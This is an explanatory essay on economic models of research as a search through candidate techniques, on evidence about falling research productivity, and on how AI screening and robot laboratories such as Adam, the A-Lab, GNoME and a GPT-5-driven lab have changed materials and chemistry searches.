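Drug companies ran far more tests but, for decades, got fewer new drugs for their money. Economists have seen a similar pattern across economies, where the number of researchers keeps rising but growth doesn't speed up. Some explain this by treating research as a search through possible techniques. We can use their models to calculate what a thousandfold increase in trials would bring, but the answer depends heavily on how good the best untried candidates are, which nobody has measured directly.

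### Combinations and the cost of testing them

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the hybrids a plant breeder makes by crossing existing varieties. A thousand methods make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Every combination that works can be combined again, so there are soon more candidates than anyone could test. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less the supply of possible ideas than the capacity to turn them into something usable.

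*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on these models, gives an example in which researchers start with 100 ideas, test all 4,950 pairs, and find that 1% work, which adds 49 ideas. With these added, there are 6,076 new pairs to test, and about 61 of those work. Growth is slow at first and then explosive, with about 1.6 million new pairs to test in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. If a test costs $1 million, the entire American GDP of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests a year, so from the seventh round on, the research budget limits how fast researchers can find new ideas.

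Suppose automation then cuts the cost of a test to $1,000. The seventh round would cost $153 billion, less than 1% of the country's annual output, and would yield about 1.5 million new ideas, compared with fewer than 18,000 from all earlier rounds combined. That would be an enormous innovation overhang. But the eighth round would involve testing about 1.2 trillion pairs and cost 57 times annual output, so a thousandfold cut in cost pays for only one more complete round.

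The burst is large because the example assumes that 1% of pairs work in every round. If the hit rate had dropped to one in a million by the seventh round, the same $153 billion would buy about 153 ideas. The example also gives every idea the same value, although the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle.

### Keeping the best draw

The number of Americans employed in research grew sixfold in the four decades before 1997, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) explains this with a model in which researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed distribution and producers use only the best one found so far. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), assumes that an inventor gets a patent only for a technique that beats every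 previous one for the same product. As the best technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so a steady flow of patents takes more and more research.

The arithmetic is the same as for record temperatures. Among K independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/K. When researchers go from 1,000 trials to 1,000,000, the expected number of new records is

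1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

So 999,000 extra trials bring about seven improvements, whatever the distribution. What the distribution determines is how big those improvements are.

### From a thousand trials to a million

Suppose first that candidates' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best of K trials then averages K/(K + 1) of the maximum. That is 99.9% for a thousand trials and 99.9999% for a million, so the extra trials improve the average best result by only about 0.1%.

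With an exponential tail, there is no maximum, but high values quickly become rare. The share of candidates worth more than x times the average is e^(−x). The best of K trials averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

times the average candidate, which is about 7.5 for a thousand trials and 14.4 for a million. Every tenfold increase in trials adds the same amount, 2.3 times the average.

A Pareto tail has many more extreme values. With an index of 2, doubling the threshold cuts the share of candidates that reach it to a quarter. The best result then grows with the square root of the number of trials, so a thousand times as many trials make it about 32 times as good.

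| Distribution of values | Best of 1,000 (average candidate = 1) | Best of 1,000,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, up to a maximum | 1.998 | 2.000 | 0.1% |
| Exponential tail | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9-fold |
| Pareto tail, index 2 | 28 | 886 | 32-fold |

These differences determine whether the search is worth its cost. At $10 a trial, the extra 999,000 trials cost about $10 million. They recover that cost only if the average candidate is worth more than about $1.4 million with an exponential tail, or about $12,000 with the Pareto tail.

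Other distributions give results in between. If the logarithm of a candidate's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of a million candidates is about five times as good as the best of a thousand. A maximum also matters less when researchers are still far below it. If the share of candidates above a fraction x of the maximum is (1 − x)¹⁰, so that good ones are very rare, the best of a thousand reaches about 52% of the maximum and the best of a million about 76%. Similarly, the 100% limit on an engine's efficiency is little guide to the value of further trials if the best engine so far is at 30%.

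All these figures assume that the trials are independent and researchers can recognise the best candidate. A million small variations on one recipe are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws. The drug industry's experience shows how much an unreliable test can reduce the gains.

### Jones's recipes

Kortum's model needs a Pareto tail to produce steady percentage growth. With an exponential tail, if the number of trials grew by a constant percentage each year, the best technique would improve by a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones showed that Weitzman's combinations remove the need for a Pareto tail.

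If each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make 1,048,576, almost exactly the increase in the table. With an exponential tail, the best recipe is worth roughly

ln(2^N) = N ln 2 ≈ 0.69N

times the average, so doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the value of the best recipe. If researchers add ingredients at a steady percentage rate, productivity grows steadily too. The exact result depends on the tail. With a bell curve, growth is half as fast, and with a bell curve for the logarithm of value, it explodes.

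Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate this rapidly growing number of recipes. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a draft of Jones (2022), discusses whether they could. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". Jones uses the joke to defend the assumption, since people can reject chicken ice cream without making any. Chess grandmasters also ignore most possible moves and still often find the best one. Jones quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations don't even enter an inventor's mind.

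But this kind of filter can also reject good candidates, as physicists' rules of thumb did with magnesium diboride. The psychohistory essay points out that growth in Jones's model slows if researchers have to spend money on every recipe, because the number of recipes needed grows faster than any research budget could.

The model can also be used to estimate how much an overhang would be worth. Suppose there are forty ingredients and researchers have tested a random million of the 1.1 trillion possible recipes. If the values of recipes have an exponential tail, the best recipe found so far would be worth about 14.4 times the average, and the best possible one about 28.3 times. Testing a thousand times as many recipes would raise the best found to about 21.3 times the average. So even when researchers have missed 99.9999% of the recipes, the best one they have may be half as good as the best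 possible. Forty more ingredients would roughly double the value of the best possible recipe, but researchers would have to be able to test the new recipes to find it.

### Evidence about the tail

The most direct evidence would come from the full results of large searches. If the distribution of candidates' values has an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best results equals the average value of a candidate, however many trials there are. With a Pareto tail, the ratio between the two results stays about the same as the search grows. At a Pareto index of 2, the best is at least 41% better than the second best half the time. If values have an upper limit, the gap shrinks towards zero as the search grows. If laboratories published every score, including the poor ones, others could check which pattern holds in each field.

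Doing this well would take many searches, because each has only one best result. Even then, a thousand trials provide little evidence about candidates that occur once in a million, because two distributions can look alike over the first thousand trials and still lead to very different predictions for the rest.

Economists have mostly used patents instead. Kortum observed that American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985. If each patent is a fixed percentage improvement, as a Pareto tail implies, a constant flow produces constant growth. But by 2019, according to Jones, the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them of domestic origin. In Kortum's model, an increase like this should have made economic growth about eight times as fast, but no such acceleration occurred. A thinner tail fits better, because the typical new idea is then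 only a small improvement and sustaining growth takes more of them each year.

Patent law also changed after 1980, so patent counts from before and after may not be comparable. Jones therefore looked at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the last century, though it fell sharply during the Second World War and was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980. This favours a thin tail for the economy as a whole, but particular fields could still have a Pareto tail. Somebody deciding whether to build a robot laboratory needs to know which kind of tail their field has.

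### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, they use the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher, also falls by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. After forty years of 5% declines, the same rate of improvement takes about eight times as much research. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that found the same pattern outside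 the United States.

These results fit the idea that researchers try the easy things first. They don't reveal the shape of the tail, because improvements become harder to find under any fixed distribution. They also don't show that few good techniques remain, because in Kortum's model with a Pareto tail, research productivity falls indefinitely even though better techniques always exist.

Much of the argument is about how to measure research productivity, as the OECD notes. Suppose a fixed team of breeders raises corn yields by two bushels an acre every year. That is 2.5% growth when the yield is 80 bushels, but 1.25% when it is 160. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders have become half as productive, although they still add two bushels an acre each year.

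Other economists find that research produces as many inventions as ever. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, and firms that patented more still grew faster. The growth that patents do not account for declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 paper that uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, also finds that the returns to research rose sharply. It attributes the disappointing growth to technological rivalry and to new technology going out of date sooner. If that is right, automated research could produce many more inventions but add less to growth than one would expect from their number.

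*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes part of the decline to the distance between inventors. It begins with interferences, the Patent Office's name for cases in which inventors independently claim the same invention. Interferences affected up to one in twenty issued patents in the nineteenth century, and the rate has since fallen by more than 98%.

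They also compared the claims of over 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023, using language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, and found that inventions have become less alike. An older method based on word counts shows the opposite trend, so the finding depends on the method. They chose between methods by checking each one against known patent interferences, people's judgements of similarity, and the Patent Office's categories.

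In their model, inventors choose positions around a circle of possible ideas and sell to nearby firms. Firms that license more distant ideas spend more to adapt them. When reaching the frontier of knowledge costs more, inventors spread out so that each can serve a larger territory. If that cost quadruples, the distance between inventors and the improvement from each invention both double. But each inventor's total spending quadruples, so a dollar buys half as much improvement. Inventors also learn less from more distant neighbours.

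Ganguli and colleagues fit their model to American data and attribute about 40% of the long-run fall in research productivity to this spreading out. The percentage depends on the structure of the model, and they allow for other causes, including the exhaustion of easy ideas and the longer training that researchers now need. They also mention Ekerdt and Wu, who find that as research expands, it draws in less able people, which lowers measured productivity.

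The spreading out probably supports the optimists' case. Fewer collisions suggest that fewer people are looking at any one part of the search space, so a useful technique there is more likely to go unnoticed. If part of the decline comes from inventors learning less from one another, software that reads every field could offset some of it. Neither would help much if the ideas themselves were running out.

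### What AI prediction adds

The researchers in Weitzman's model need a way to decide which combinations to test. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) examines two ways AI might help. The first is to give researchers access to more existing knowledge. In the paper's model, a researcher can use A^φ of the world's A pieces of knowledge, where φ is less than 1. With a million pieces and a φ of 0.5, a researcher can use 1,000. A better search tool that raised φ to 0.6 would increase that to nearly 4,000.

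AI can also help researchers predict which combinations will work. In the model, a researcher with Z possible combinations makes discoveries at the rate

β(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

where β is a constant and θ measures how well discoveries keep up with the number of combinations. As θ approaches zero, discoveries grow only with the logarithm of Z, as the best recipe does in Jones's model. Since Z is 2 to the power of the number of pieces, four times as much accessible knowledge then yields about four times as many discoveries. Better prediction could raise θ, and even a small increase has a huge effect when Z is large.

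Just 266 ideas can be combined in about 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to the psychohistory essay, Agrawal and colleagues doubt that any AI could keep searching the possible combinations efficiently as knowledge grows, although it could speed up discovery for a while.

*Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) presents a later model that includes the cost of testing. An AI ranks the candidates by their chance of success, and people test those whose chance is at least the break-even rate. With the earlier figures of $100,000 for a success and $1,000 for a test, that rate is 1%.

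Better prediction can increase or reduce the number of tests. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, of which 50 would work, and nobody can tell them apart. Each has a 0.5% chance of working, which is too low to justify a test. If an AI can pick out 500 candidates that include 40 of the good ones, the chance for each of those rises to 8%, and testing them becomes worthwhile. A laboratory would then run 500 tests instead of none and find 40 techniques that would otherwise have been overlooked.

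Now suppose that 200 of the 10,000 would work. Each has a 2% chance of working, so all are worth testing, and the laboratory finds all 200 at a cost of $10 million. If an AI can put 190 of them into a group of 1,000, the laboratory tests only that group. It saves $9 million and misses ten techniques worth $1 million in total, so the AI makes research more profitable but slightly increases the number of techniques overlooked. The optimists' prediction of many new discoveries therefore applies mainly to fields where testing isn't yet worthwhile, unless the savings pay for searches elsewhere.

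Agrawal and colleagues point out that the prediction models behind the ranking learn from past successes and failures, but researchers have little incentive to publish failures, and companies keep data to themselves. Few people run experiments in the sparsely explored parts of a search space, where overlooked techniques are most likely to be, because each experiment has a low chance of success. The models therefore have little data from those parts. Agrawal and colleagues see a role for public policy, since a failed experiment there can still help everyone by improving later predictions.

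In the latest version of their work, published in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) divide research into four stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. They calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of the four stages. Weak testing therefore limits the gains from the other stages, but doubling the productivity of any one stage still doubles the total. That seems optimistic, because if a laboratory's robots are already busy all day, doubling the number of good designs will mostly mean more designs waiting to be tested. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgement will stay hard for AI to replace for perhaps ten years, though they don't rule out that AI will acquire it.

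### Supercomputers and novel papers

These models predict that research should benefit from combining AI with a lot of computing power. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) quotes a Microsoft blog post saying that the company could examine perhaps 1,000 candidates with supercomputing alone, but 32.5 million in 80 hours if AI screened them first. With perfect screening, the larger search would raise the best result from 7.5 to 17.9 times the average if the candidates' quality had an exponential tail, or multiply it by 180 if it had a Pareto tail with an index of 2. Actual gains would be smaller, because the AI only predicts how the candidates would perform.

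Bianchini and colleagues looked for such benefits in more than five million papers published from 2000 to 2024 in 27 fields. They identified AI research from keywords and supercomputer use from the acknowledgements. A paper counted as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After they adjusted for factors such as the researchers' institutions and earlier citations, a paper that used neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5% chance of being novel. For papers that used both, the chance was 16%, well above the figure for either alone. Papers that used both were also more likely to be among the most cited 1% in their field. In biochemistry and related subjects, 5% of them were.

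These figures don't measure how much of the difference AI and supercomputers caused. Bianchini and colleagues warn that more capable researchers and elite institutions may have adopted these tools earlier. Earlier citations are a rough guide to researchers' ability, and they don't measure how promising a particular project is. Supercomputing centres often choose between competing proposals, so the projects that get time may have been better from the start. The measure of novelty also favours computational work, because people who build software and AI models usually give them new names, which don't always refer to new techniques.

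A lottery for computing time would provide much better evidence. If a centre had more good proposals than it had computing time for and chose among them at random, researchers could compare what the winners and losers went on to discover.

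## Robot laboratories and automated manufacturing, 2009 to 2026

A supercomputer can rank millions of candidate materials in a few days, but somebody still has to make the promising ones and measure them. In the cookie experiments at Google, a program chose the recipes and people baked them. In a robot laboratory, machines also carry out the experiments, and software uses the results to choose the next ones.

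*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The software keeps a summary of current knowledge, selects one or more experiments, and translates them into instructions for the equipment. The machines make and measure the samples, the software updates its summary, and the cycle repeats.

If a cycle takes t days and covers n samples, the laboratory runs n/t trials a day but can learn from its results only 365/t times a year. Adding robots increases n and also shortens t, but it stops shortening t once the slowest physical step limits the cycle.

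### Adam, Eve and a search for new reactions

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University in Wales built Adam and described it in *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009).

Adam worked on yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes encode them. According to Scientific American, Adam's software proposed genes that might encode these enzymes and used a model of yeast metabolism to predict what an experiment would show if a proposal was right. Adam's equipment then grew yeast strains and measured how cloudy the cultures became.

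According to *Machine vs USPTO*, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and took 6,657,024 measurements, or about 330,000 per hypothesis. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* reports 12 discoveries, which King called modest but real. The most important was that three genes encode the same enzyme.

Biologists had overlooked these links even though the yeast genome had been public since 1996 and yeast is cheap to grow. Researchers at the University of Cambridge analysed Adam's hypotheses to learn why. One likely reason is that when three genes encode one enzyme, removing a single gene changes the yeast's growth only slightly, so detecting the change takes many careful measurements. Few biologists would have spent months on those measurements for one gene.

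Some of Adam's growth experiments lasted up to five days, which would limit a laboratory to 73 rounds a year.

King's next robot, Eve, screened possible drugs. Its most significant finding was that triclosan, an antimicrobial compound common in toothpaste, may help against malaria.

Chemists have also used robots to look for unknown reactions. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) describes a robot that searched for reactions among more than 1,000 possible combinations of starting materials. It first tested random combinations and used spectra of the mixtures to check whether anything had reacted. A model then predicted which untried combinations were most reactive, and the robot tested those next. After the robot had tested about 10% of the combinations, the predictions were more than 80% accurate, and the search had found several new reactions.

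But as Musslick and colleagues point out, machines like these search only within limits people set. The reaction robot could rank the combinations on its list but could not add a new starting material.

### Counting the reactions nobody has tried

Amines and carboxylic acids are two cheap and very common families of chemicals. Chemists nearly always join them through a reaction called amide coupling, which makes up almost a third of the reactions used to invent drugs, according to the University of Michigan. In 2020 Tim Cernak's group at the university asked how many other ways there might be to join them.

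The group kept the two starting materials the same and used a program to vary which of their atoms join and how. Springer Nature Communities' *A map of reactions*, the group's own account, reports 320 possible reactions. Nearly all were unknown, although most would produce structures that appear in drugs or natural products. Cernak said in *A map of reactions helps control molecular properties* (2020) that the thought of hundreds of reactions "just waiting to be invented" kept him awake at night. In the laboratory, the group also turned the same two simple molecules into six different products by using six sets of conditions.

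The map of 320 included only reactions that seemed plausible. Zhang, Mahjour and colleagues dropped that restriction in *Exploring the combinatorial explosion of amine–acid reaction space via graph editing* (2024). They took eight atoms around the point where the two molecules meet and counted every way to rearrange the bonds without giving any atom a number of bonds it can't have. They found 55,964,558 transformations. Many lead to the same molecule, and merging the duplicates left 222,740 products. Excluding those with more than four rings or more than six bond changes left 80,941.

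These figures are the closest thing in chemistry to a direct count of untried techniques, but they measure the search space rather than the innovation overhang, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignored whether each reaction could work. Chemists would be missing about 800 reactions if they could find a practical route to one product in 100, but only about eight if they could find one for one product in 10,000.

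At least one reaction on the map has worked in the laboratory. Cernak's group used rapid automated screening to invent a way of joining an amine and an acid into an ester, a kind of compound common in fragrances and medicines. *Development of copper-catalyzed deaminative esterification using high-throughput experimentation* describes a reaction of this type. One success is little evidence of how many other reactions on the map would work. Failures would also be hard to interpret, because a reaction that fails with one catalyst may work with another, so ruling out a single reaction could take thousands of trials.

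Chemists have also carried out unknown reactions without noticing. Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass-spectrometry records for reactions that nobody had recognised at the time (described in Ding, 2026, *Scaling Science*). These records show the masses of the molecules in a sample. The search itself needed only computing, because the original chemists had already run the experiments, and the team confirmed some of the reactions with new experiments.

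### The A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

Solid powders are harder to automate than liquids because they vary in how they flow and pack, and many need milling before they will react. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tried to automate work with powders in 2023. Its targets came from a database of calculated crystals, and all were stable or very nearly stable, meaning they should have little or no tendency to turn into other compounds.

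*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory made each target material. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making the target, based on similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product, and recorded how it scattered X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program looked for a better recipe.

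That program assumed that solids usually react two at a time. It recorded 88 such reactions during the project and used them to skip trials. If a new recipe formed intermediate compounds already seen in earlier trials, the program could predict the remaining steps. This cut the number of possible recipes for a target by up to 80%. The program also avoided intermediates that release very little energy when they turn into the target, because that last step tends to be slow. For one phosphate of calcium and iron, a route with a larger final release of energy increased the yield by about 70%.

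The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The group then made two more with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

Much of the dispute is about disorder in crystals. In a mixed crystal of table salt and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of position at random. The usual calculations cannot represent a position that is part sodium and part potassium, so they assign each atom a fixed place, which creates an ordered crystal. If the list of known crystals contains only the disordered form, a program will label the ordered one as new. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the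 claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The ordered and disordered forms can scatter X-rays almost identically, and the A-Lab's automatic analysis could not reliably tell them apart.

They also criticised how the group tested its claims. A good match between the X-ray pattern and the target is weak evidence if a mixture of known compounds matches equally well, so chemists must first try to explain the pattern with known materials. Later, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reported that an automatic comparison took only seconds to find close matches in the database of known crystals for all 43 compounds. Two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition.

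In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software and not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, and judged four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, counting partly disordered versions of targets as successes.

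The A-Lab is therefore poor evidence that chemists have overlooked many materials, but better evidence that robots can quickly work out how to make a given compound. It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% produced their target. Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the laboratory, said in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that a chemist might make a new compound in two weeks with luck or have nothing after six months. Of the A-Lab's 36 successes, 30 came from the recipes based on published ones, so they did not depend on the laboratory learning from its own results.

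Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 clear failures. The robots heated each sample for only four hours and could not regrind it and heat it again. When people did this by hand at higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the laboratory has since become faster and now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop it at night, and a graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

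### From predicted crystals to useful ones

Google DeepMind published a much larger set of predictions on the same day as the A-Lab paper. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a set of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. The group generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to pick the promising ones. They then checked each pick with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and retrained GNoME on the results.

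After six rounds, the share of picks that passed the check had risen from less than 6% to more than 80%. The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those already in the databases. The final list had only 381,000, because many of these were less stable than other new crystals. Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, including those known only from calculations.

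However, the 80% hit rate measures how often one calculation agreed with another. When the group applied a more accurate calculation to the new crystals with two or three elements, 84% still came out as stable. Even a perfect calculation of this kind would be a limited test because it ignores temperature and doesn't show how to make the crystal. It would also reject diamond, which is slightly less stable than graphite under ordinary conditions.

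Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time of publication. That is 0.2% of the final list, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so the figure is not a success rate. At the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 311 years to attempt all 381,000. A hundred such laboratories would need about three years, so making the crystals is a large but possible job if the robots can carry out the chemistry.

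Merchant and colleagues also looked for possible uses for the stable crystals they predicted. They identified 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for batteries, 25 times as many as an earlier search had found, and about 52,000 with the layered structures that interest electronics researchers. People still have to make and measure these candidates. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

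Disorder is also a problem for newer prediction tools. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) gives the example of MatterGen, a Microsoft program that predicted an ordered oxide of tantalum and chromium. When chemists made the compound, the metals were disordered.

A useful discovery may lie in an unmeasured property of a known compound, as it did with magnesium diboride, so longer lists of stable crystals may not be the most valuable output. Laboratories that measured many properties of each compound might find more useful techniques than laboratories that made new compounds and recorded only their X-ray patterns.

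### A language model with a robot laboratory

Researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks recently let the language model GPT-5 design experiments for Ginkgo's robots in Boston. They wanted to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a lysate, a liquid extract of broken-open bacteria, instead of in living cells. The mixture also needs DNA, energy sources, salts and other ingredients, so the number of possible recipes is enormous.

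Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the robots tested 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 cost of the best published recipe. The yield also rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the search. The group took the $698 from the earlier publication and did not rerun that recipe in its own laboratory. After the third round, the staff switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the way they prepared the lysate. For the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the best published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but several things had changed at once. Running the published recipe with the new DNA and lysate would have shown how much the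 new recipes added.

Besides adjusting quantities, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra ingredients in its notes on the early rounds. These included cheaper building blocks that the published recipe also used, though GPT-5 had not yet seen them there. Several of the proposed ingredients ended up in the best recipes. A language model can therefore add to the search space, which the reaction robot could not do. GPT-5 also suggested enzymes that might have helped, but the staff could not buy most of them.

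Test validity was a problem here too. The robots ran the reactions in 384-well plates, where less oxygen probably reached the mixture. The cheapest recipe and one other each made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, but in the plates they made only 0.29 and 0.72. The plate results alone would have ranked the cheapest recipe far too low, so people retested a varied selection of recipes by hand in tubes.

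OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, the cycle of experiment and revision. The project's timing suggests that this cycle could be faster. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds would have needed about five days of reaction time if all the plates in each round had run side by side, but the project took six months. Preparing materials, finding new ingredients, fixing inaccurate dispensing and waiting for machines probably took up much of the remaining time.

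Other laboratories have reported fast searches. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tested 30 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals in two hours, and attributes much of the system's value to the human expertise built into its software. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes a laboratory that found brighter light-emitting crystals among billions of possible recipes. No laboratory can make billions of samples in 12 hours, so this one must have excluded nearly all the recipes without making them.

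### A search through 100 million combinations

Suppose that a chemist wants to make a new reaction work and can choose from 100 catalysts, 100 ligands (molecules that attach to a catalyst and change how it behaves), 50 solvents, 20 bases and 10 temperatures. That makes

100 × 100 × 50 × 20 × 10 = 100,000,000

combinations. Ten robots that each run 100 trials a day would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years. At $10 a trial, the search would cost $1 billion.

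A chemist with a good theory could shorten the lists to, say, 10 catalysts, 10 ligands, 5 solvents, 4 bases and 3 temperatures. The robots could test the remaining 6,000 combinations in six days. But if each shortened list has a 90% chance of including the option used in the best combination, the chance that all five do is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

If the chemistry is simple enough, a model can make most of the trials unnecessary without ruling out any options. When each option raises or lowers the yield by a fixed amount, regardless of the other choices, 276 numbers are enough to describe the yields of all 100 million combinations. The robots could in principle estimate these numbers from 276 well-chosen trials. If options also affect one another in pairs, for instance because a ligand works well with one catalyst but badly with another, the model needs 26,866 numbers.

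| What the chemist can assume | Trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000,000 | 274 years |
| Known intermediates rule out 80% | 20,000,000 | 55 years |
| Theory shortens each list | 6,000 | 6 days |
| Each option acts separately | at least 276 | about 7 hours |
| Options also interact in pairs | at least 26,866 | 27 days |

Real measurements vary, so the last two rows would need several times as many trials, but the search would still take days or months instead of centuries.

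The hardest case is a reaction that works only when all five choices are right. Every near miss then yields nothing, so the model has nothing to learn from. If ten such combinations exist, 3,000 random trials have only a 0.03% chance of including one, but if any combination in the best thousandth would do, the same number of trials has a 95% chance of finding one. Robots with good models should therefore quickly find techniques that give some sign of working when they are nearly right, while those that give no sign could stay overlooked. Even a thousand robots would need almost three years to test every combination.

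A wrong model can also do harm. Musslick and colleagues mention simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked better than using a theory to choose them. Records of failures help to prevent this. In one study that Ding describes, a model trained on both failed and successful attempts to make crystals recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose.

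### Building variants automatically

Chemists can test a new recipe by changing the amounts in a mixture, but engineers have to build a new pump or wing to test it. In traditional manufacturing, most of the cost of a single variant is preparation. Suppose a mould for a plastic part costs $10,000 and takes four weeks to make, after which each part costs $1. A 3D printer needs no mould and makes the part in a day for $50. Testing 100 designs one after another would cost about $1 million and take nearly eight years with moulds, but $5,000 and 100 days with the printer.

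These prices are only illustrative, but automation can make a neglected search worthwhile in this way. The mould becomes cheaper than the printer after about 200 copies of one design, so the printer is a poor way to make the final product. It is useful for the search, which needs only one copy of each design. But printed parts are often weaker between layers, so a design that breaks in the test might have survived if it had been moulded.

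Musslick and colleagues compare the automation of science with that of industry, which began with assembly lines for identical goods and now also makes customised products. They identify an obstacle in automated laboratory equipment, which often costs millions of dollars and suits only one field. Materials scientists, for example, have been able to reuse relatively little of the machinery developed for drug discovery. Robots may therefore take a long time to reach a field with few researchers, even if it has many overlooked techniques.

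Automated factories could reduce this cost if they built the laboratory equipment too. Some forecasters expect robots to build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need, so industry could keep expanding with little human labour. If the ten robots in the chemistry example doubled in number every year, they would finish all 100 million trials in just over eight years instead of 274. If they doubled every six months, they would take about four and a half years.

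That growth depends on the supply of every robot part. If robots could make all their own parts except computer chips, their number could double only as fast as the supply of chips for them. A chip factory takes years to build and needs very specialised machines, so early growth could be much slower than robot assembly times suggest. Mines, power lines and permits could also slow it. Nobody has yet run an industry that reproduces itself, so any estimate of its doubling time is speculative.

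### Processes that stay slow

Unlimited robots would not make concrete harden faster. Builders usually judge its strength after 28 days. An automated workshop could cast a thousand different beams at once, but ten batches, each designed using the results of the last, would still take 280 days. Crops take longer still, since most places get only one or a few harvests a year.

Wear tests take even longer because they measure what happens after years of use. Engineers can sometimes speed them up with heat. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 °C rise, so a plastic that has to last ten years might age by the same amount in about 57 days at 60 °C above its normal temperature (3,650 days divided by 2⁶). But the heat may also melt the plastic or start a reaction that would never happen in normal use, which makes the result wrong. Engineers can check a heated test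 only by comparing it with parts that have aged at the normal speed.

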